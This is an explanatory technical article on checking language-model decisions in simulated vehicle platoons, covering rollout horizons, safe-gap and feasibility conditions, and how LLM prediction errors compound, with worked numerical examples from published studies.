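# Safety checks for language-model controllers in vehicle platooning: simulated look-ahead, feasibility constraints and conservative fallback actions

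## What is a vehicle platoon, and what does a language model do in one?

A vehicle platoon is a string of vehicles that drive close behind one another and coordinate their speeds by radio. The first vehicle is the leader, the rest are followers, and each follower's predecessor is the vehicle directly ahead of it. Engineers have worked on platoons for decades, mainly for motorway trucks, and have usually controlled them with short formulas that compute a new acceleration many times a second. Since 2023, researchers have also tried using large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for part of this work. The model receives a text description of the traffic and returns a decision. Because the decision is sometimes wrong, some designs check it before it reaches the vehicle's throttle and brakes. How much safety such a check can guarantee depends first on what the platoon has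 to do and how much of it the model controls.

A vehicle driving this close behind another meets less air resistance and burns less fuel, which matters most for trucks. Closer spacing also fits more vehicles onto a lane. If cars 5 m long travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with 20 m between them, each occupies 25 m of lane and 2,160 pass a fixed point in an hour. Reducing the gap to 10 m raises the flow to 3,600 cars an hour.

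A short gap between vehicles leaves less margin for error. Suppose two vehicles travel at the same speed, the front one brakes to a standstill, and the follower brakes just as hard but starts late. The gap then shrinks by the speed multiplied by the delay. If the gap is 20 m and the delay is one second, vehicles travelling at 15 m/s lose 15 m and stop 5 m apart. At 30 m/s they would need 30 m, so they collide.

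### Gaps, radio and string stability

The gap (headway in much of the literature) is the distance in metres from a vehicle to its predecessor. Dividing it by the vehicle's own speed gives the time gap, so a 20 m gap at 15 m/s is a time gap of 1.33 seconds. Adaptive cruise control (ACC), now common in ordinary cars, measures the gap and the closing speed with onboard sensors and adjusts throttle and brakes to hold a set distance. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds data that other vehicles send by vehicle-to-vehicle radio (V2V), typically their speed and acceleration. With this data, a follower can learn that its predecessor is braking before the gap noticeably changes.

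A CACC controller can be quite simple. The one in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, holds a set speed when no vehicle is in sensor range or the time gap exceeds two seconds. It has other modes for closing a gap and for holding it, and developers added a collision-avoidance mode when they built the controller into SUMO.

The motion itself takes two equations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Communication-Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, give the usual version for a straight road, in which a vehicle's acceleration changes its speed, and the difference between its predecessor's speed and its own changes the gap. If every vehicle holds its acceleration constant over a time step of Δt seconds, this comes to:

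new speed = speed + acceleration × Δt

new gap = gap + (predecessor's speed − own speed) × Δt + ½ × (predecessor's acceleration − own acceleration) × Δt²

Suppose a follower is travelling at 17 m/s, 20 m behind a predecessor that holds 15 m/s, and brakes at 2 m/s² for half a second. Its speed falls to 16 m/s, but the gap still shrinks to 19.25 m because the follower is faster than the predecessor throughout. That is only 25 cm more than if it had not braked. An acceleration command changes speed directly but changes the gap only through speed, so a dangerous gap is usually the result of decisions made several steps earlier.

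Errors also travel from one vehicle to the next. If the leader briefly slows by 1 m/s, the first follower must react, then the second must react to the first, and so on down the line. A platoon has string stability if such a disturbance shrinks, or at least does not grow, as it passes from vehicle to vehicle. If each follower's dip in speed is a tenth larger than that of the vehicle ahead, the eighth vehicle in the line slows by almost 2 m/s, so a controller that looks good on two vehicles can still be unusable on eight. If each dip is a tenth smaller, the eighth vehicle slows by less than 0.5 m/s.

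### The eight-vehicle test task

Much of the work on learned platoon control uses one simulated task. Chu, Chinchali and Katti built it for *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* (2020) to compare reinforcement learning methods, in which a program uses rewards and penalties to learn a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. Eight vehicles drive in a single line for 60 seconds, and the controller makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Each vehicle knows its own gap, speed and acceleration and receives the same measurements from vehicles up to two places away. The target gap is 20 m, and the target speed after the manoeuvre is 15 m/s.

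The task has two scenarios. In "Catch-up", every vehicle starts at 15 m/s with the right gap except the first, which starts 60 to 80 m behind its target and has to close up while the others follow. In "Slow-down", the whole platoon starts at 1.5 to 2.5 times the final speed with gaps of 20 m, and the target speed falls steadily to 15 m/s over the first 30 seconds. Taken literally, that puts half the range of starting speeds above the task's own speed limit. The planned deceleration is gentle, between 0.25 and 0.75 m/s², and the hard part is getting eight vehicles to slow together while they are close to each other. Neither scenario includes an emergency stop.

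The safety limits throughout are a gap of at least 1 m, a speed of at most 30 m/s, and acceleration or braking no stronger than 2.5 m/s². A gap below 1 m counts as a collision, which ends the run and brings a large penalty. Chen and colleagues kept the same limits in 2023 and assumed, for simplicity, that all vehicles can accelerate and brake equally hard.

A vehicle can be within these limits and still have no permitted action that would keep it from reaching the vehicle ahead. For example, a follower might be travelling at 20 m/s, only 5 m behind a predecessor that holds 15 m/s. Its gap and speed are both within the limits. But even at full permitted braking, the follower needs two seconds to slow to 15 m/s, and in that time it covers 5 m more than its predecessor, so the gap closes to zero. A test that checked only the present state would not detect this problem.

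The learned policies in the original study did not set accelerations themselves. A formula from traffic research, the optimal velocity model, did that. It assigns a preferred speed to each gap: zero at 5 m or less, 30 m/s at 35 m or more, and a smooth curve between. It then computes

acceleration = α × (preferred speed − own speed) + β × (predecessor's speed − own speed)

and the policy merely chose whether each of the two weights, α and β, should be 0 or 0.5. At a gap of 20 m the preferred speed works out at exactly 15 m/s, so the formula settles at the task's target on its own.

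Even with that help, collisions were frequent in the Slow-down scenario. Chu and colleagues ran six trained controllers through 50 new episodes of each scenario. None collided in Catch-up, but in Slow-down the best collided in 8 episodes and the worst in all 50. The average gaps and speeds reported for Slow-down exclude the episodes with collisions. Chu and colleagues say that avoiding collisions should come first, but that safe learning was outside the scope of their paper. Their plots of the first and last vehicles under the two best controllers show that the first vehicle reached its target gap and speed, but the controllers had trouble removing the disturbance further down the line, which is a problem of string stability. They suggest that the simple formula underlying the controllers, or delays in the shared information, may be the cause.

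Later groups used slightly different versions of the task. In *Scalable Model-based Policy Optimization for Decentralized Networked Systems*, Du, Ma and colleagues (2022) trained policies on the same eight vehicles and showed them settling at a 20 m gap and 15 m/s in Catch-up, but did not restate the limits. Some of the same researchers published another version of the simulator in 2024. In *MACRO-LLM*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the 2023 one, adapted that version for a controller in which language models negotiate the vehicles' accelerations. They kept the 60-second duration, the 20 m gap and the 15 m/s target speed but lengthened the step to 0.5 seconds, so a vehicle at target speed covers 7.5 m between decisions instead of 1.5 m.

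It is not entirely clear whether MACRO-LLM inherited all three limits with its simulator. It almost certainly kept the acceleration limit. Two vehicles count as agreeing when their proposals differ by less than 0.1 m/s², and MACRO-LLM defines that threshold as 0.02 of the full range of permitted accelerations. The range must then be 5 m/s² wide, which matches limits of −2.5 and +2.5 m/s². The paper gives no figures for the minimum gap or the top speed, and the published prompt has only a placeholder where the constraints belong. Given where the simulator came from, 1 m and 30 m/s are the natural guess.

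### Three jobs for a language model

Designs differ widely in how directly the language model controls the vehicles. The earliest used it as an adviser. In *LLM Adaptive PID Control for B5G Truck Platooning Systems* (2023), de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo supply feedback on performance to a truck platoon's conventional PID controller, which computes its correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. The language model is now several generations old and the design is mainly of historical interest, but it has the advantage that a formula still controls the trucks if the advice is poor, and engineers can limit how much the advice changes the formula.

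In a second arrangement, the model chooses manoeuvres. *ConvoyLLM* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement for a convoy of eight vehicles spread over a three-lane motorway. Each vehicle has its own language model, Llama 3.3, which receives a written description of the road, the surrounding traffic, the neighbouring convoy vehicles and the current task, along with a few similar past situations from a shared memory. The model outputs one of five choices: change lane left, change lane right, accelerate, decelerate, or idle, which in practice means following the vehicle ahead. Ordinary software converts the choice into a target lane and speed. A planning formula then calculates a path that keeps the vehicle at the desired distance from its neighbours (10 m in the same lane, 5 m in the next), and a conventional controller steers and sets the acceleration.

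The conventional layers did not make the convoy safe. Lu and colleagues ran 50 simulations at each of three traffic densities and counted a run as successful if all eight vehicles covered a kilometre without a collision. The success rate was 76% with 20 other vehicles, 72% with 30 and 64% with 40. Failing roughly a quarter or more of one-kilometre trips is far from what a road vehicle needs, although Lu and colleagues considered the results a good balance of safety and efficiency. They do not break the failures down by cause, so the language model may not have caused all of them, and a stronger model might have done better. In their system, the model's choice goes straight to the planner, with no step in between that predicts the outcome of a lane change and rejects it if the outcome is bad.

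In MACRO-LLM, the model has the third and most exposed job, which is setting the acceleration. Other designs of this kind could ask the model for a target speed and leave the acceleration to a conventional controller. Each vehicle runs its own copy of a language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, and observes its own state and that of its immediate neighbours. The model predicts and judges the consequences itself before proposing an acceleration for its own vehicle and recommending others for the neighbours. The vehicles exchange proposals for up to three rounds, and then each decides its own acceleration. Chen and colleagues call this strategic coordination and say that MACRO-LLM is not meant to be a high-frequency controller. For practical use, they propose adding a faster conventional layer underneath. In their main benchmark runs, though, the simulator queries the language models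 at every half-second step and moves the vehicles using the resulting accelerations.

When the model only advises, its mistakes must pass through a control law before they affect the gap between vehicles. When it chooses a manoeuvre, a bad choice still goes through a planner designed to keep its distance. When the model writes the number that goes into the speed equation, a misplaced minus sign turns braking into acceleration, and the only protection is whatever check is applied before the answer reaches the vehicle.

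### What the language model is supposed to add

Researchers consider language models despite these risks because formulas like the ones above, though quick, light on computing power and open to mathematical proof, leave a lot out. Lu and colleagues argue that rule-based control copes badly with changing multi-lane traffic, where the convoy may have to let a vehicle join or rearrange itself around an obstacle, and that strategies fixed in advance lack flexibility when something unexpected happens. In a 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues add that classical designs depend on a precise model of the vehicles, which is often not available, and that those that optimise their plan while driving need a lot of computing power.

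Trained policies avoid some of this, but they take a long time to train and are tied to their training setting. Chen and colleagues trained three reinforcement-learning controllers for the platoon task to compare with MACRO-LLM. On a single graphics card, one took about 39 hours to train and another about 75, and the controllers must be retrained if the number of vehicles changes. A language model needs no such training. It already has general knowledge about traffic, its goals and constraints can be written in plain language, and it can send a neighbouring vehicle its planned action and the reason for it. The same MACRO-LLM framework, with different prompts, also ran a simulation of pandemic control in which the agents represented schools, shops and hospitals.

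This argument is stronger for ConvoyLLM's problem than for the eight-vehicle line. Joining, leaving and re-forming a convoy among other traffic involves many kinds of situation, and rules for all of them are hard to write. Keeping vehicles 20 m apart in a single lane is a single kind of situation, and control engineers understand it very well. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on Catch-up, two classical controllers matched speeds more closely than the language models did, although MACRO-LLM kept the gaps steadier. The single-lane task is still useful because its physics is simple enough to work out exactly which actions are safe, so a mistake by the model, or by a check on it, is easy to recognise.

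### On the road

Platooning has reached public roads mostly in trials. Daimler's truck division announced in 2019 that it would pull back from platooning because fuel savings in real American traffic were smaller than it had hoped. Companies have since put most of their effort into self-driving trucks that travel individually. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in 2025.

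None of the three language-model systems above has been tested on a road. Lu and colleagues worked entirely in SUMO and name real-world deployment as future work. MACRO-LLM has also controlled only simulated vehicles, and Chen and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and physical hardware for later study. Every collision rate and gap error reported for these controllers therefore comes from simulated vehicles, which respond exactly as their equations specify.

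The checks on such controllers have three parts. First, a look-ahead, or rollout, predicts step by step the gaps and speeds that would follow a candidate action. A feasibility check then tests the action and its predicted consequences against limits such as the minimum gap. If no proposed action passes, the controller takes a fallback action, which is meant to be more cautious than the rejected ones.

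## How far and how accurately must the look-ahead see?

A look-ahead protects a vehicle only if it reaches far enough to include the danger and predicts gaps and speeds accurately enough to detect it. In MACRO-LLM, the language model predicts two half-second steps and does the arithmetic itself. A longer look-ahead would reveal more dangers, but each added prediction builds on the earlier ones, including their errors.

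### What a one-second horizon misses

Suppose a follower travels at 25 m/s, 20 m behind a predecessor that holds 15 m/s. The closing speed, the rate at which the gap shrinks, is 10 m/s. At the braking limit of 2.5 m/s², the follower needs four seconds to match its predecessor's speed, and the gap shrinks by 20 m to zero in that time. No permitted action can keep the gap above 1 m or any other minimum. The gap changes as follows under full braking from the first moment.

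| Step | Time (s) | Closing speed (m/s) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8.75 | 15.31 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 7.50 | 11.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.25 | 7.81 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 2.81 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A two-step rollout ends at one second, when the gap is 11.25 m and the follower's speed is 22.5 m/s. Both are well within the limits, so the check passes. The gap first falls below 1 m at the seventh step.

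In this situation, one second is too short a look-ahead to distinguish good actions from bad ones. After one second, the gap would be 10 m if the follower held its speed and 8.75 m if it accelerated as hard as the limit allows. Both actions also pass the check, and the gaps after the hardest braking and the hardest acceleration differ by only 2.5 m.

The more serious mistake happens half a second earlier. With the same speeds and a gap of 25 m, full braking would still leave 5 m to spare. If the follower holds its speed for one step, it reaches the hopeless state above. A two-step check predicts gaps of 20 m and 15 m and accepts holding speed. This is a false acceptance, where the check passes an unsafe action as safe, and it happens even if every number in the rollout is correct.

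### How long the horizon has to be

Call the closing speed c and the braking limit b. If the predecessor keeps its speed, full braking removes the closing speed in c / b seconds, and the gap stops shrinking at that moment. This gives

horizon needed = c / b

gap needed = minimum gap + c² / 2b

The rollout has to continue with full braking after the candidate action to test whether the vehicle can still avoid a collision. If the candidate action is an acceleration, the horizon grows by up to one second, because the vehicle can spend half a second speeding up and another half second losing the added speed.

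One second is enough to remove a closing speed of up to 2.5 m/s. Removing 5 m/s takes two seconds, or four steps. Removing 15 m/s, the difference between the test task's top speed and its target speed, takes six seconds, or twelve steps, and 45 m of road.

The look-ahead must cover a longer period when the predecessor brakes. If two vehicles travelling at 15 m/s both brake at the limit until they stop, but the follower starts one step late, the gap shrinks by 7.5 m. Less than 1 m of that is lost in the first second, and the rest is lost gradually until the follower stops at 6.5 seconds. From 30 m/s, the gap shrinks by 15 m and the manoeuvre lasts 12.5 seconds, or 25 steps.

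Chen and colleagues chose two steps as a compromise between the depth of the check and the length of the prompt, which is defensible for ordinary driving. In their GPT-4o runs the standard deviation of speed across the platoon averaged about 0.2 m/s, so closing speeds probably stayed well below 2.5 m/s most of the time. But brief peaks could have been higher, and the benchmark had no emergency stop, so there were few situations in which a short rollout could fail. They list the same two-step horizon for all their experiments, including runs where the vehicles consulted the language model only at every tenth step. In those runs each plan had to last five seconds, with a simple rule in a lower control layer to keep the vehicles within the limits between consultations.

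Planning further ahead does not by itself prevent collisions. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) had two simulated cars approach a merge point, each controlled by its own copy of a language model and limited to the same acceleration of 2.5 m/s². Every second, the model planned the car's accelerations for the next four seconds, and the car carried out the first second of that plan. In 110 trials, OpenAI's o3 had no collisions, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro collided in 25%. The software checked only that each plan had the right format, so it did not block unsafe plans.

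The two models also used speed differently from people. In the human data, who merged first depended on both the cars' projected positions and their relative speed. Mohammad and colleagues found that both models' choices also depended on projected position, but relative speed had no significant effect on o3's choices and affected Gemini's in the opposite direction to people's. These results may not carry over to keeping a gap, which is a different task from choosing who goes first at a merge, or to newer models, since both of these date from 2025. Still, closing speed is squared in the gap formula, so a model that neglects it will misjudge the cases where the horizon matters.

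### A safe end state instead of a longer horizon

A check can use a short rollout if it also tests whether the following vehicle could still brake in time to keep the minimum gap when the rollout ends. If the vehicle ahead holds a constant speed, the final predicted gap must be at least the minimum gap plus c² / 2b, where c is the closing speed at the end of the rollout and b is the follower's braking deceleration.

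In the first example, one step of full braking leaves a gap of 15.31 m and a closing speed of 8.75 m/s. The escape needs 16.31 m, so the test fails at the first step instead of the seventh. In the example that began at 25 m, holding speed for one step leaves 20 m, but the escape then needs 21 m, so the test rejects that action. Full braking leaves 20.31 m and the escape then needs 16.31 m, so the test accepts it. The two-step rollout could not distinguish these two actions.

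This works because the rest of the manoeuvre is known in advance. Once the follower is in a state from which full braking is certain to succeed, there is no need to simulate each step of that braking. Control engineers use sets of such states in the same way. Under the right conditions, this gives them recursive feasibility, meaning that accepting a safe action now guarantees that a safe one will exist at the next step. The simple formula here does not provide that guarantee, because it assumes that the predecessor keeps its speed. A version that allows for a braking predecessor needs larger gaps.

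A short rollout without an end test gives little evidence of later safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for learned predictors in general, a short rollout can be useful for choosing actions without showing that a long-term safety condition holds, because what happens after the rollout can still decide the outcome. MACRO-LLM has no published end test, and it relaxes its constraints after the first step because later predictions are less certain. This is reasonable for comparing plans, but a safety test should tighten the constraints instead, because a less certain prediction calls for a larger margin.

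### Wrong numbers and wrong vehicles

Chen and colleagues report several errors in the language models' predictions. Numbers were sometimes imprecise in rollouts of more than one step. Models sometimes confused the vehicle in front with the one behind. When a prompt contained several similar names, a model could attribute a proposal to the wrong vehicle or lose track of which vehicle it was controlling.

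Most of the remedies are changes to the prompt, and the language model still performs the rollout. The prompt includes worked examples of how an acceleration changes the gap to each neighbour, and rules of basic physics, such as that a vehicle accelerating harder than the one ahead closes the gap. Every query opens with the vehicle's name. Messages between vehicles follow a fixed format, and the system checks whether the sender and receiver match.

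Chen and colleagues also rely on the relaxed constraints after the first step to handle imprecise arithmetic, because looser limits make the verdict less sensitive to small errors. This helps when an error would have led the check to reject a sound action. But when the model predicts too large a gap, a looser limit makes the check more likely to accept an unsafe action.

Confusing the vehicle in front with the one behind is more dangerous than a rounding error. Suppose the follower is again travelling at 25 m/s, with its predecessor at 15 m/s and another vehicle behind it at 25 m/s, all 20 m apart. A model that swaps the two neighbours will predict that the gap ahead stays at 20 m if the follower holds its speed, when it actually halves in one second. Rounding 15.31 m to 15 m introduces an error of only 31 cm. Better arithmetic does not prevent a swap, but a program that reads each neighbour's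 position from a fixed field does, unless the sensor data are wrong.

How often these errors happen is unknown, because Chen and colleagues give no rates, either before or after the remedies. They also do not compare the gaps the models predicted with the actual gaps, although the simulator computes the latter at every step. The only evidence is indirect. In Catch-up, the typical gap error (root mean square) was 1.24 m when the controller ran on GPT-4o and 2.91 m when it ran on the smaller GPT-4o-mini. On the pandemic task, the small model did about as well as the large one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the platoon task demands more numerical precision, which is plausible, but weaker negotiation between the vehicles could produce the same difference.

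### How errors build up along a rollout

Even with perfect equations, an input error shifts the predicted gap further the longer a rollout runs. A 0.5 m/s error in a vehicle's speed shifts the gap by 0.5 m after one second and 2 m after four. A 0.5 m/s² error in its acceleration shifts the gap by 0.25 m after one second and 4 m after four, because its effect grows with the square of the time.

A language model can also make a new mistake at each step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start from a model that gets each step right with probability p, never corrects itself, and makes independent errors. It completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, this probability is 98% for two steps, 92% for eight and 79% for 24. To complete eight steps correctly 99.9% of the time, a model needs about 99.99% accuracy per step.

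Their experiments suggest that actual performance can be worse. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several common words, then named words in turn and asked for a running total. The models did not have to plan or recall anything from training. Nearly all of them got the first step right, but even for the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 answering without written reasoning, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on each step also fell as the task went on.

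Part of the reason was the models' own earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the conversation, the models made more new errors. This happened with larger models too, but not with versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering. This implies that a wrong gap in a rollout can pass its error forward and, in a model without that training, also make the next calculation less reliable.

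Prediction errors also compound in models other than language models. *A Probabilistic Lateral Motion Prediction Model with Improved Response Fidelity* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a car's sideways motion. When each prediction started from fresh measurements, the error in sideways speed was 0.0117 m/s. When the network ran on its own predictions through a whole recording, that error rose to 0.3067 m/s and one coordinate of the car's position was off by 77 m. Selecting the network by its accuracy over a hundred steps instead of one reduced the position error to 6 m, with almost no loss of one-step accuracy. A rollout therefore needs testing at the length the controller will use.

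*REARL* (2026) uses language models to adjust a traffic simulation so that it matches real data. Errors in the spacing between vehicles grew over time under every method compared, and their size depended on which language model the system used.

The survey *World Models* (2026) describes two ways to limit the growth of prediction error. One is to branch short rollouts from real states, and the other is to predict several future steps at once. MACRO-LLM already benefits from short rollouts because it restarts from the simulator's current values at each decision, so an error in one rollout does not carry over to the next. If the accelerations are constant, the two motion equations also give the gap after four seconds directly, without computing the seven steps before it.

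### Are newer models still bad at this?

The MACRO-LLM study used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and other models that are also well behind current ones. The best recent models calculate far more reliably. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could chain in one answer while staying at least 80% accurate. Large models that had to answer without reasoning first, such as DeepSeek-V3, chained no more than about six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

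The formula above turns these figures into a rough estimate for a platoon. GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 10,000 steps, so about one in 1,200 eight-step rollouts would contain an error. A one-minute run with eight vehicles involves at least 960 decisions, or roughly one faulty rollout per run. Gemini 2.5 Pro would produce about 14 faulty rollouts per run. These estimates understate the errors, because updating the state of several vehicles takes more arithmetic than one addition, but many of the errors would be too small to change the verdict.

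At least some models still become less accurate as the number of steps grows. In *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026), which uses medical calculations, GPT-4.1-mini scored 96.5% on one-step problems and 88.5% on three-step ones. Qwen3 fell from 95.5% to 68%, but its reasoning version fell only from 96% to 93%. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) reports that accuracy also declines as arithmetic procedures get longer, including in models with more than 100 billion parameters, and that the size of the numbers does not fully explain the decline.

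Models can also fail suddenly as a task gets longer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tests models on counting items in a list. One frontier model counted correctly up to 317 items, apart from a few isolated errors, and then failed within a narrow range of lengths. Another could count to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 with a different separator. Across 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, the median gain from reasoning was zero. A model that makes no errors in a dozen test rollouts may therefore be close to a limit that a longer prompt or another number format would expose.

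For the best reasoning models, calculation is probably no longer the main obstacle in a rollout of two to eight steps. It is still an obstacle for smaller models that answer quickly, which Chen and colleagues suggest running locally to cut delay and cost. No comparable measurement exists for the front-back error in newer models.

### Predicting the world and predicting other drivers

A world model is a program that predicts how an environment will change in response to actions. Research on using language models as world models has moved quickly, mostly in text-based environments. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested them in five environments, including household tasks, science experiments, a text adventure and online shopping. The model was given the history and the next action and had to predict the environment's response. Only exact matches counted as correct.

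GPT-4o got 44% of the household replies right, and 57% after seeing three examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the prompted models, reached 77% with examples. Training on recorded episodes helped far more. An open model with only 7 billion parameters, trained on about 40,000 episodes per environment, scored 99.9% on the household tasks and 98.6% on the science ones.

Li and colleagues also had agents act inside the trained model and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In the three environments with fixed rules, the replayed actions succeeded 91% to 96% as often as actions the agents chose in the real environment. In the open-ended shopping environment, they succeeded 67% as often.

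In all these environments, only the agent acts, whereas in a platoon every vehicle chooses its own acceleration. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, studied prediction with several actors using records from the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players write their orders in secret and all the orders take effect together. Models had to predict the next board, given either every player's orders or only one player's.

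OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol predicted the whole board correctly in 40.5% of cases when it was given every player's orders, but in only 7.5% when it was given one player's. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the game records, fell from 65.1% to 20.8%. In the phases with the most interaction, no model did better than assuming that everyone else would do nothing. Asking GPT-6-Sol to predict the other players' behaviour as well raised its score from 7.5% to only 11.9%, and using larger models helped little. In data from the betting market Polymarket, hiding the other traders' orders did less harm, because the agent's own large order often moved the price.

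Errors accumulated here too. Ni and colleagues scored the predicted boards piece by piece after five rounds, with 100 being perfect. Given all the orders, GPT-6-Sol scored 96.4 when it was given the true board before each prediction and 83.4 when it worked from its own previous prediction. Given only one player's orders, it scored 86.6 and 53.9, respectively.

The errors also affected which actions the agents chose. When an agent used a trained model to pick the most promising of several candidate actions, adding candidates raised the predicted gain but hardly changed the actual gain, because the agent was picking actions that the model overrated. MACRO-LLM also selects among candidates by predicted score and could have the same problem, though nobody has measured it there.

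### What carries over to vehicles

The low scores on text environments exaggerate the difficulty for a platoon. They count exact matches, which require the right objects, facts and wording, whereas a vehicle's state is a few numbers, the rules take two equations, and an error of a few centimetres is usually harmless. The results with trained models are more relevant to platoons because they show that even small models can learn fixed rules almost perfectly. But a team that wanted to train a model on platoon dynamics would generate the data with a simulator, and could use that simulator for the rollouts instead.

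The finding about other actors is closer to the platoon's problem, although a follower knows more than a Diplomacy player does because vehicles announce their plans by radio. Vehicles can still deviate from them. In one example from Chen and colleagues, vehicle 1's acceleration changed from +1.8 to −1.3 m/s², which vehicle 2 had not predicted. A change of that size alters the gap by about 1.6 m in one second.

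Vehicle 2 responded by reducing its braking from 1.05 to 0.82 m/s². Chen and colleagues present this as a sensible correction that avoids overreacting. If vehicle 1 was in front, as the numbering suggests, braking less would close the gap faster. Whether that was safe depends on the size of the gap, which they do not report.

The other difference is that physical limits keep a predecessor in this task from braking harder than 2.5 m/s², whereas a Diplomacy player may do something entirely unforeseen. If a rollout assumes that the predecessor will hold its speed, it can overestimate the gap by at most 1.25 m after one second and 20 m after four. A follower therefore hardly needs to know its predecessor's intentions over a short horizon. Over a long one, the check can assume the hardest possible braking instead of predicting what the other driver will do, but this requires a larger gap.

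### A language model or an ordinary simulator?

Language-model rollouts are attractive in practice because nobody has to build a separate model of the environment. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026) argue in *WMLLM* that separate models scale poorly to large, discrete and only partly visible problems, and that they add the work of coordinating two components. In their system, one language model predicts the result of each proposal before an outside evaluator scores it. When all methods were limited to 3,000 evaluations, the system's best molecule designs scored higher on average than those of the rival methods.

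That argument applies much better to molecules than to platoons. Molecular properties are hard to predict, so even a rough forecast from a language model is useful, and the evaluator corrects each mistake before it matters. A single-lane platoon already has a forward model that needs little compute, and on the road a wrong prediction becomes apparent only after the vehicle has acted on it.

A language model can also reason about intentions. If a neighbouring vehicle announces that it will slow down to let a lorry merge, the model can predict that it will brake, whereas an ordinary simulator must be given the neighbour's acceleration. The Diplomacy results are a reason not to trust such forecasts, but a forecast can still help a vehicle choose a smooth and efficient action, as long as the safety test does not depend on it.

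Driving simulation provides some direct evidence of how accurate ordinary rollouts are. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) uses simple motion equations to predict a car's path, usually two seconds ahead. Across 5,362 collision predictions made in the last two seconds before a simulated collision, the predicted time of impact was off by 0.18 seconds on average, or 1.8 m at a closing speed of 10 m/s. The sample includes only moments when the rollout predicted a collision, so it doesn't show how often the rollout missed one, which would be a false acceptance.

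For the eight-vehicle task, the simulator is better than the language model at calculating consequences. It makes no arithmetic errors, does not confuse the vehicle in front with the one behind, and can look 25 steps ahead as reliably as two. MACRO-LLM already passes other calculations to an external numerical module, which could also run the rollout. The language model would still propose the accelerations and explain them to the other vehicles. The simulator should get the current gaps and speeds directly from the sensors, because the language model could still mix up front and back when copying them into the request.

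The simulator itself can be wrong. Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator may come with stated assumptions under which it is valid, while a learned one depends on its training data and on how well it generalises. Stated assumptions are easier to examine, but they can still be false. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) distinguishes describing motion by positions, speeds and accelerations from reproducing the mass, friction and contact forces behind it.

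The platoon equations assume that a vehicle immediately achieves the acceleration it commands. If a heavy load or a wet road reduces the available braking from 2.5 to 2 m/s², removing a closing speed of 10 m/s takes 25 m instead of 20 m. A rollout that still assumes 2.5 m/s² will accept gaps up to 5 m too short, whether a language model or a simulator computes it.

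## What must a feasibility check contain to guarantee safety?

Even a perfectly accurate rollout helps only if the check tests it against the right conditions. Some conditions limit the present state, like the eight-vehicle task's limits on gap, speed and acceleration. Others require that the vehicle will still have a safe action later. Limits on the present state are easy to write into a prompt or program, but a vehicle can meet all of them even when a collision is already unavoidable.

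The check's conditions on the future should ensure recursive feasibility, meaning that each accepted action leaves another acceptable action for the next step, whatever the other vehicles do within their limits. If the vehicle starts in a safe state, it then has a safe action at every step of the journey.

MACRO-LLM's check does not have this property, because it loosens its constraints after the first step and has no published end test. Chen and colleagues score each predicted state beyond the next step as one if the language model classifies it as feasible and zero otherwise.

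### The safe gap

The simplest condition that keeps a safe action available compares two stopping distances. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v takes v / b seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v / 2, so it covers v² / 2b metres. Suppose the predecessor, at speed v_l, brakes as hard as it can (b_l). The follower, at speed v_f, carries on unchanged for a delay of d seconds and then brakes at its own limit (b_f). The follower must not use up more road than the gap plus the predecessor's stopping distance, so

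safe gap = v_f·d + v_f² / 2b_f − v_l² / 2b_l + minimum gap

For a controller that decides every half second, d is at least 0.5 seconds, because a follower that has just chosen an action cannot change it until the next decision.

Suppose a follower is travelling at 16 m/s, 20 m behind a predecessor at 15 m/s, and both have the task's braking limit of 2.5 m/s². If the follower holds its speed for one 0.5 s step, it covers 8 m and then needs 51.2 m to stop, while the predecessor needs 45 m. With the 1 m minimum, the safe gap is 15.2 m, which is less than the actual 20 m, so the check accepts the action. If the follower instead accelerates at 2.5 m/s², it covers 8.3 m, reaches 17.25 m/s and needs another 59.5 m to stop. The safe gap is then 23.8 m, so the check rejects the action. The strongest acceleration it would accept is about 1.4 m/s².

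Most of this margin is there in case the predecessor brakes. If the predecessor were certain to hold its speed, the follower could safely hold its own speed with a gap of only 1.7 m.

The condition is recursively feasible when the follower brakes no harder than the predecessor. The check accepts an action only if full braking from the next step onwards would be safe, even if the predecessor brakes fully in the meantime. If the predecessor brakes less than that, it will be further ahead and moving faster, which leaves more room. Full braking therefore always passes the next check, although a gentler action may well pass too.

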